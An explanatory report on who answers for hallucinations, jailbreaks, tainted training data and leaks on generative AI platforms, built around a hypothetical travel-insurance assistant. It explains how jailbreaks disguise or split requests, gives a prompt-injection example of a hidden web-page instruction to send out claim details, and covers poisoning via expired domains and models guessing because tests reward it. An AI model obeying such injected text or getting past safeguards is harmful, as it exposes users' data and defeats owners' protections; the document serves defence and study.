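# Platform owners' responsibility for hallucination, jailbreaks, training data and data leaks in generative AI

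## What a generative AI platform is and what its owner controls

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or audio after learning patterns from a large body of existing material. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for governments. Most firms that want such a model in a product therefore rent or download one trained by someone else. A generative AI platform is a service that connects these firms with model developers by supplying a model, or a place to distribute models and apps, along with the rules for using it.

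NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that a weakness in one widely used model can affect a range of applications and their users. Each application also adds vulnerabilities of its own, such as the exposure of its own data. This raises questions of responsibility when a chatbot gives a traveller a false answer or reveals another customer's details, because the cause may lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built the app, or the way the model and app were connected.

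Research on digital platforms predates generative AI and already has names for the parties. *Generative AI and its Transformative Value for Digital Platforms* (Wessel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform owner, who runs the platform and sets its rules; "complementors", who add products and services; and end users. A plainer name for a complementor is "third-party developer", and its product is a third-party app.

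### Five kinds of platform

The simplest kind of generative AI platform is a model sold through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer's program sends text to the model, which stays on the owner's machines, and gets text back. The owner can update the model, filter the traffic or close the developer's account at any time.

The owner of a chatbot with an app directory also controls the screen where people use the apps. OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers for ChatGPT in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), the apps let people order groceries or search for an apartment without leaving the conversation.

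Owners of model hubs have much less control. On a hub such as Hugging Face, people upload models for others to download, and the hub's owner usually trained none of them. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Downloaders are also at risk. NIST warns of attackers who publish models with hidden faults, some of which persist after further training.

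An open skill registry works similarly but hosts smaller items, called skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent (a model with tools that let it take actions) loads for a particular job. Anyone can publish a skill, so the registry's owner can only scan, label and remove them.

Another kind of platform is a search or social service with a built-in model. Google and Microsoft, among others, have been adding generative AI to their core products. Such a service may have no app developer. The outside parties are then the people whose pages and posts the model reads, and most of them never agreed to any developer rules.

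### The parts of an app, and who can change them

In a hypothetical example, a travel insurer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their cover and claims. It rents a model through an API and lists the assistant in a chatbot's app directory. For simplicity, the model, chatbot and directory all belong to one platform owner.

The base model is the general model on which this app and many others run. The owner collected and filtered its training data, trained it, and then adjusted its behaviour with further rounds of examples and feedback. The insurer can adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, perhaps a few thousand past replies by its own claims staff. The insurer can shape the assistant more cheaply by writing system instructions, which describe the assistant's job in ordinary language and are placed before every customer's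 message. To supply facts, the insurer can use retrieval, in which its software finds the relevant passages of the policy and gives them to the model with each question. Filters are separate checks that block harmful material entering or leaving the model.

Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that she has missed her connection in Madrid and asks whether her policy will pay. The chatbot's model selects the insurer's app and sends it a short extract of the conversation. The insurer's server fetches the policy passages, adds its system instructions and sends everything through the API to the hosted model, which drafts an answer. The server returns the draft to the chatbot, whose model writes the reply that the customer reads. A model has handled the question three times, but the insurer wrote the instructions only for the second, when the hosted model drafted the answer.

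| Part of the assistant | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its training data | Owner | Owner; others see what the owner publishes |
| Chatbot's own instructions and filters | Owner | Owner |
| Fine-tuning examples | Insurer chooses them; owner's machines run the training | Insurer and owner |
| Assistant's system instructions | Insurer | Insurer; they pass through the owner's machines |
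| Policy documents and customer records | Insurer | Insurer; fetched passages pass through the owner's machines |
| Insurer's server | Insurer | Insurer |
| Directory listing | Insurer writes it; owner approves it | Everyone |
| Full conversation | Customer and chatbot | Customer and owner; insurer gets an extract |
| Final wording of the reply | Owner, through the chatbot's model | Customer and owner |

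Several rows follow OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ("plugin" is its current word for what the directory lists) forbid a developer's server from pulling or reconstructing the full chat log. They also limit commerce to physical goods and bar the collection of protected health information, so an insurer listed there could explain a policy but not sell one, and would have to get a customer's hospital records another way. According to OpenAI's submission page, after a plugin is first published, changes the developer makes on its own server take effect without a new upload, provided they pass automated checks.

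None of the three parties has enough information to explain a wrong answer alone. The customer sees only the reply. The owner handles nearly all the traffic but does not know whether the policy excludes missed connections. The insurer knows the policy and sees an extract of the chat, but it cannot see the model's full reasoning because developers using hosted models get only the visible output and sometimes a summary of the reasoning, as the Mozilla.ai post *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes.

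### Four risks

A hallucination is false or unsupported output presented as fact. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that her policy covers a missed connection when it doesn't.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are all the measures against harmful output or use, including training a model to refuse, filters and account bans. For example, someone might use a jailbreak to get the insurer's assistant to explain how to forge a medical certificate.

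Training data can be invalid because it is inaccurate, out of date, unrepresentative or unlawfully obtained, or because an attacker has tampered with it. For example, some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there for the next developer to collect.

Leakage is the disclosure of sensitive information to someone not entitled to it. The information may come from the training data, documents an app retrieves, or another person's conversation.

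People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material that it reads, against the wishes of its user or developer. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually a victim in a prompt injection. For example, the assistant might fetch a hotel's web page to check a cancellation date, and the page might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, to send the customer's claim details to an outside address. (NIST defines prompt injection more broadly, to include a "direct" form that the user carries out.) An owner can therefore ban a user for jailbreaking, but gains nothing by banning a customer who is the victim of a prompt injection.

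### Why the rules of an app store fit badly

App store owners' existing rules for outside developers may not suit generative AI platforms, because they assume a predictable core. Wessel and colleagues describe the usual platform design as a stable core to which apps connect through standard interfaces. A phone's operating system, for example, gives an app the date in the same format every time, so a reviewer who tests the app on Monday can reasonably expect the same behaviour on Friday. A generative core accepts any sentence as input, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists inconsistent output from identical input among the known shortcomings of current systems. A reviewer who tests an app on such a core therefore sees only a sample of what it may do. The owner can also replace the underlying model, and the app's behaviour may then shift even though its developer has changed nothing.

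On a generative AI platform, the unpredictable part is the owner's own model. App stores have always carried web browsers and social networks, whose content no reviewer could inspect in advance, but those products belonged to developers, whom the store could hold to account. OpenAI's guidelines require plugins to "behave predictably and reliably" and to return accurate results. That is a fair demand on the insurer's server, which looks up a claim number the same way each time. It is harder to apply to the sentence the customer reads, because the owner's model wrote it.

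*Complementor Value Co-Creation in Generative AI Platform Ecosystems* (Heimburg, Schreieck and Wiesche, 2025) names the two traits that cause the trouble. Open-endedness means that the model takes all kinds of input and produces diverse, unpredictable output. Inscrutability means that nobody can confidently predict which output an input will produce. The paper's case study of developers who build on OpenAI's models found four ways that they compensate for these traits. Developers write system instructions; the insurer might tell the model to answer only from the policy text. They provide context data, such as the customer's own policy. They curate user input, perhaps by replacing the free text box with fields for a destination and a travel date. They also revise the output, for instance by holding back any answer that cites no clause.

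How much of this a developer can do depends on where people use the app. Heimburg and colleagues compared stand-alone apps, whose developers control the interface, with apps embedded in ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls it. On its own website, the insurer could use all four methods. Inside the chatbot, the customer types into the platform owner's interface and reads the owner's wording, so the insurer has little control over the input and can revise only its own draft of the answer. The directory may bring the insurer more customers, but it weakens two of the four methods for keeping answers correct.

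Developers who use these methods are in part doing the platform owner's work. One pattern in the case study, the "reap logic", consists of structuring the exchange with the model so that the core becomes reliable enough to use at all. On an older platform, that reliability came with the interface. If a thousand developers each write their own instruction to stop the same model making things up, they are repeating a job its owner could do once. The other pattern, the "differentiation logic", draws on exclusive data or specialised processing. No owner could take that over, because no owner knows what each insurer's policies exclude. This suggests a rough division of labour in which the owner answers for faults that recur across apps and the developer answers for those that only local knowledge can catch. The study does not settle the matter, because Heimburg and colleagues asked how developers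 create value, not how many errors survive their efforts or who should bear the resulting losses. None of the four methods, however, changes the base model or the data behind it.

*The Platform Liaison Role* (Fischer and Beimborn, 2026) suggests that firms dependent on outside AI platforms create a dedicated role for dealing with the platform's owner, including managing risks jointly. The idea is only theoretical so far, and the paper offers five propositions for others to test. It also assumes that the owner is willing to manage risks jointly with a customer of the insurer's size.

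### The owner's levers

Platform researchers divide the ways an owner governs a platform into control mechanisms, decision rights and incentives. OpenAI's plugin directory has examples of each. Verifying developers' identities and reviewing submissions are control mechanisms. An approved developer chooses when to publish, which is a decision right. Plugins that prove useful and popular may get better placement, which is an incentive.

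Ubonsiri (2026), in *A Layered Governance Perspective on Generative AI–enabled Platforms*, argues from a literature review that owners now have to apply these levers to three layers, namely AI contributors, the AI modules at the platform's core, and complementors, whom the owner governs partly with generative AI. An app store's rulebook deals mostly with complementors, but much of what can go wrong with the insurer's assistant begins in the data behind the model or in the model's tendency to answer when it should not. Such a rulebook also leaves out decision rights over the core. For example, if the owner retires the model version on which the insurer tested its assistant, somebody has to decide how much notice the insurer gets and whether it may stay on the old version meanwhile. Ubonsiri's review maps such problems and proposes research on them, but it does not measure which lever works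 at which layer.

Platform owners do not always set the rules alone. Teachers write the questions on Dugga's school exam platform, which makes them its complementors. In *New AI technology supports teachers*, an undated launch notice for a question generator built with Microsoft's Azure cloud team, Dugga's chief information officer promised a usable exam in under a minute and added, "We actually change nothing in the way teachers work". Many teachers disagreed and feared that the tool would replace them. It produced content that only they had produced before, which is the source of tension that Mayer, Kostis and colleagues (2024) set out to study in *The Emergence of Generative AI Platforms*.

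*Shifting Dynamics* (Mayer, Kostis and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, describes what happened next. Dugga first treated the AI as the supreme creator of content. After the teachers resisted, it moved to rules under which people and AI work on content together. It promoted guardrails, encouraged teachers to personalise what the generator produced, and argued that the tool was legitimate. The teachers gained influence because the platform now depended on them to curate the AI's output. Wessel and colleagues call this a "reverse trajectory", because companies are usually expected to start with AI as an assistant and end with automation.

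This is one case from one company, and the teachers had unusual leverage because Dugga needed their judgement about what makes a good exam and could not get it elsewhere. If an insurer withdraws from a large chatbot's directory in protest, the owner loses only one listing.

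## Hallucination: why models state falsehoods and what an owner can change

When an insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers a missed connection, the model may have guessed, misread the right clause, or correctly read last year's version of the policy. A platform owner can do a lot about guessing and something about misreading, but it can't control whether the insurer keeps its files up to date.

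### Why predicting text produces false statements

The first stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text how probable any given piece of text is. Post-training is the name for the later rounds of examples and feedback. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that the first stage produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. (Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.)

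The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random but plausible falsehoods, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Those above a certain cut-off count as valid and the rest as invalid. If the model's probabilities don't separate facts from falsehoods, it will sometimes produce falsehoods when it writes. Roughly,

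rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

The exact bound subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. The first is the number of valid answers divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which is tiny for a question such as a person's date of birth. The second measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, which ordinary pretraining keeps small.

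Birthdays are the standard example because nothing in a person's name hints at the date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result, which left out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

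Like a person's birthday, an exclusion in a travel policy may appear once on the web or not at all, and a model can't infer it from general patterns. A model that has learned a great deal about travel insurance can only make a likelier guess about whether a particular insurer pays for a connection missed because of a strike.

Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and spells the word letter by letter, correctly answers 1. Better models make fewer errors of this kind. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and a better model may just repeat them more fluently.

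Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although people sometimes conclude from such proofs that it is. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it has limited use. Their bound applies to models whose probabilities match the training text, and post-training can change those probabilities.

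### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess.

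Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

If the threshold is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) If the insurer's assistant has a 0.6 chance of being right about the missed connection, answering scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer scores +0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0.

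| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 0.6 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

No single threshold suits every app. A pub quiz app can use 0.5, while an insurer might want 0.9 before its assistant tells anyone that a claim will succeed. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold in the instructions partly because the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users. If an owner trained its model to respect any stated threshold, the insurer could set its own in the system instructions. Only the owner can do that training, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models respect stated thresholds.

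Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" are still prestigious. Kalai and colleagues named GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among them. A year after that paper, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, still listed scores on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

### Training for abstention, and what the rates measure

Training a model to decline to answer when it is unsure looks feasible, because models have some information about how reliable their answers are. The pretrained GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and other research has found signs in models' internal activity that an answer is likely to be wrong.

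*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gives credit for abstention. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that employs the researchers, computes a net score, which is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Abstaining carries no penalty. This amounts to the rule above with a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, with 79% of its answers correct.

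The same test yields a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. This means that 4% of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers, not that 4% of all its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher rate. If its net score is the share right minus the share wrong, it answered 12% of the questions wrongly out of the 21% it failed to get right, for a rate of about 57%. Its high net score therefore comes more from its many correct answers than from abstaining when it would have been wrong. At the insurer's threshold of 0.9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, though a model that adjusted to the heavier penalty would presumably answer fewer questions.

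A low rate isn't enough either, because a model that knows little can do well on this measure by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In September 2026, on the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranked an even smaller model first, at 1%. Rates vary widely among large models. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, listed rates from the same test of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight. A gap of that size suggests that how often a model declines to answer depends heavily on choices made in training.

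When a model abstains, it avoids some errors but leaves more questions unanswered. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model was wrong on only 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the lowest share of the models compared. But it answered "Unsure" to 55.2%, so it was right on at most a third. An insurance assistant that abstained at that rate would send most of its customers to the call centre.

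Owners' own figures need the same care. OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-6 Astra 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure appears under "Alignment", where the text describes an evaluation of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. The benchmark seems to count cases such as a model claiming access to a tool it lacks, which has little to do with whether it gets a policy exclusion right. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the published 4.2% to 2% and then back. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model didn't even give the number of test items.

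That report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also describes a test that does concern facts about the world. The test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and counts a response as a failure if it contains any error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors and that the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that a later and smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, cut the share of responses with factual errors on OpenAI's internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7% at a low reasoning setting. If those benchmarks also consist of hard cases, a developer can take the improvement seriously but cannot use the 16.7% to predict how often its own app will be wrong.

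### Retrieval and citations: the test of Google's AI Overviews

With retrieval, the model reads a document instead of recalling a fact. This is the obvious remedy for the insurer, since its server can fetch the policy. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search or retrieval reduced hallucination. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which web retrieval together with extended reasoning lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%.

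Models can still state falsehoods when they use retrieval. A model trained to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. It can also misread a passage or find one that is out of date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many accurate answers, but also old figures presented as current and rules from one of the UK's four nations presented as if they applied in all of them. Travel insurance involves many facts that change or vary by place, such as entry rules and compensation limits. Retrieval also exposes a model to pages that someone planted for it to find.

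Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, use retrieval on a very large scale. In spring 2026 many outlets reported that they were about 91% accurate. The figure comes from a test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is Oumi's own account of the test. Oumi took questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, and entered them into Google. Its software took a screenshot of each overview, converted the image to text and collected the passages it cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, a model it had built for the purpose, to judge whether the cited passages supported each claim.

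Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess after Google switched to its Gemini 3 model, 1,472 (91%) were correct. But more than half of the correct ones (842) contained at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. The remaining 630, or 39% of all those assessed, were both correct and fully supported. Across all the overviews, the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

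A newer model gave fewer wrong answers, but its citations were a worse guide to where the answers came from. Oumi compared Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on 158 questions for which it had usable results from both. Wrong overviews fell from 11% to 6%, while correct overviews with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. (The Decoder gives the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but Oumi's diagram gives them as shares of all 158.)

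A claim rated "unsupported" may still be true but missing from the cited passage. Oumi checked the passages that Google's links highlighted, and Webb concedes that Gemini may have drawn on other parts of those pages, or on sources that Google doesn't show. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one that produced the verdicts, and it hand-checked only a small sample of those verdicts, including 25 accurate overviews.

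Google told the press that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for, and said it preferred its own corrected subset. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This addresses the objection about errors, but not the objection that SimpleQA differs from ordinary searches.

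Models used to cite works that did not exist. In the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026), Губайловский reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. A real link that doesn't support the claim may be harder to catch, because a reader who clicks it finds a respectable page on the right subject and may stop checking. Showing citations also leaves the checking to users. In June 2026, a Munich court did not accept Google's defence that users can check for themselves.

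An owner could check drafts itself, using Oumi's method. A second model compares each sentence with the retrieved text and gives it a label such as supported, inferred or embellished, and the owner removes or rewrites the sentences that fail. This would address unsupported claims but would not catch a claim that accurately repeats a false statement from a retrieved page. A strict setting would also have removed a third of the claims in Google's overviews, many of them presumably true.

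### Sixteen thousand wrong summaries a second

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) applied the test's error rate of about 10% to Google's more than five trillion searches a year. That gives 500 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 16,000 a second.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every search shows a summary. Some don't; Oumi's software had to repeat searches that came back without one. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) puts the total at up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, or about 7,100 a second. This matches a 9% error rate if half of all searches show a summary.

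Also, the error rate comes from a set of deliberately hard questions, and everyday searches are probably easier, which would lower the count. But Oumi marked an overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained, so an overview with the right date and false details around it would pass. Google handles roughly 159,000 searches a second. If, for illustration, a quarter of them showed a summary and one summary in twenty were wrong, Google would still show about 2,000 wrong ones a second. The total stays large under any plausible choice of fractions, and Schneier's figure looks more like an upper limit than an estimate.

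### Restricting topics and correcting reported errors

An owner can also stop its model from answering certain kinds of question, or make it answer them only from approved sources. This works best where the topic is easy to recognise and a good authority exists, as with voting deadlines or the dose of a common medicine. It works badly for the insurer, because "Am I covered?" is both a high-stakes question and the one the assistant was built to answer. A more useful restriction would let the model quote the relevant clause and explain the claims process but leave the decision on coverage to the insurer's staff.

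OpenAI's system card shows that the company measures its model's answers to health questions and tries to improve them. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' uses of a chatbot, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Restricting answers can also do harm, since a person who gets no answer may go to a worse source. But a score in the sixties is low enough that an owner could reasonably restrict answers to the riskiest questions.

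Finally, an owner can correct the errors that people report. OpenAI's test on flagged conversations counts all errors and also checks whether a new model repeats the specific mistake that a user reported. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to repeat reported mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the owner can collect this feedback from real use across thousands of apps.

It depends, however, on somebody noticing the error. A traveller who believes a false statement about her insurance cover has no reason to flag it until the insurer rejects her claim, perhaps weeks later, and by then she is more likely to complain to the insurer than to report the answer in the chatbot. Neither of OpenAI's measures shows whether the person who got the wrong answer later received the right one. A fix in the next model also comes too late for her, whereas the insurer can correct its own documents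 the same day.

### Which errors belong to the owner and which to the insurer

In the chatbot's directory, errors can also enter when the owner's model extracts part of the conversation and when it rewrites the insurer's draft.

| Error in the insurer's assistant | Who can reduce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The extract leaves out that the customer booked her two flights separately | Only the owner | Pass on the facts that the app needs |
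| The chatbot's model drops "unless you booked separately" from a correct draft | Only the owner | Check the final reply against the draft |
| The hosted model tends to guess when the policy does not settle the question | Only the owner can change the tendency | Train for abstention; the insurer can hold back drafts that cite no clause |
| The server fetches last year's policy | Only the insurer | Keep the documents current |
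| The policy itself is ambiguous about missed connections | Only the insurer | Rewrite the clause or send the question to staff |
| The draft applies one country's rules to a resident of another | Mostly the insurer | Ask where the customer lives before answering |

The insurer also has some influence over the hosted model. According to Blake, the First Page Sage study found that a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%, which leaves nearly three quarters of them. Fine-tuning is riskier. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Gekhman and others in which training a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. An insurer that wants its assistant to answer questions about a policy is probably safer supplying the policy text with each question than training the model on it.

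The dropped condition in the second row is the hardest error for the insurer to accept, because its own system worked. Only the platform owner has both the insurer's draft and the final reply, so it could check the reply against the draft before the customer sees anything, using the kind of claim check that Oumi ran on Google.

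## Jailbreaks: how layered safeguards work and where they fail

A jailbreak found in one insurer's assistant may also work in every other app on the same base model, whereas a wrong answer about a missed connection affects only that insurer's customers. The insurer can narrow what its assistant will discuss, but it usually can't retrain the model. An attacker it blocks can then try another developer's app, because only the platform owner can fix the weakness in all of them.

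In June 2026, all of Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest general-release model, Claude Fable 5, because of one reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, so developers had no time to prepare. Access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks later. Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because weaker models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities.

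A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works across many harmful questions, whereas a narrow one unlocks only one kind of answer. Owners worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. Attackers may disguise a request, break it into harmless-looking pieces or get the model to disguise its answer. These tricks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on an advanced science test from 74% to as little as 32%, though others lowered it much less.

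### Refusal training

The first layer of defence is the model itself, which the owner trains during post-training to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap may overstate the newer model's advantage. OpenAI notes that in a similar test, the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores.

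An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%, so the attacker would probably get through. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one request tends to refuse close variants, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. Because attackers can retry, OpenAI runs a harder test that a model passes only if it withstands every one of a set number of attempts.

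More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran with the security firm Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Davies, who leads the institute's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), credits most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment, including in separate filters.

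### Filters on input and output

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built and tested such filters. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude then generated many example requests and answers of both kinds, which Anthropic translated into other languages and rewrote in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained one filter for requests and another for answers on these examples, adding harmless requests to reduce false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

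In an automated test, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded against the unfiltered model and 4.4% against the filtered one. The filters added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Over two months, 183 participants also spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But they were attacking an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the 0.38 points were measured on a different version.

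In a later public demonstration, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four people had answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because Anthropic did not fix any vulnerabilities during the week and because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions.

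### Why most flags are wrong

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter stops will be harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests (its sensitivity) and stops 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate) would stop 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

harmful requests stopped = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

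harmless requests stopped = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

share of flags that are right = 950 ÷ (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

Perfect sensitivity would add only 50 correct flags. The share of flags that are correct depends mainly on the false-positive rate and on how rare the harm is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns in ChatGPT would contain disallowed sexual content. At that frequency, about 40% of the same filter's flags would be correct. An owner can therefore block some common harms automatically with few wrongful blocks, but a bioweapons filter will mostly stop students and scientists.

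Owners get better results by putting a check that uses little compute in front of a filter that uses more. The first check can raise many false alarms because it only flags requests and doesn't refuse them. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. The second filter then reads about 2 million requests instead of 100 million. If it catches 96% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly stops 0.5% of the harmless ones, the totals are as follows.

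| Of 100 million requests | One filter | Cheap check, then costly filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of stopped requests that were harmful | 0.9% | 8.7% |

If the costly filter adds 50% to the cost of each request it checks, running it on 2% of the traffic adds only 1% to the total cost. The first check is the weak point, because a harmful request it misses never reaches the second.

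In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) built Anthropic's second generation of filters on this principle. They first replaced the two separate filters with one that checks each answer together with the request behind it, because a disguised answer is easier to spot alongside the request. This cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. So they added a probe before the filter, a simple test of the numbers the model has already computed while processing the conversation. The probe requires almost no extra computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to the filter.

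| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 automated attacks succeeded | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 points more than without filters | 0.05% in a month of real traffic |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack results come from different tests, so they don't show how much the success rate fell. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak of the newer system. OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to the security firm NeuralTrust. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the answer.

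### Monitoring, human review and repair

A patient attacker can spread a harmful project over many conversations, none of which looks dangerous alone. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for such patterns. It also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and owners can also check users' identities or ban them. These measures work less well for the insurer's assistant, because all the insurer's customers reach the hosted model through the insurer's account. The owner can't follow one suspicious customer from chat to chat unless the insurer labels each customer's requests.

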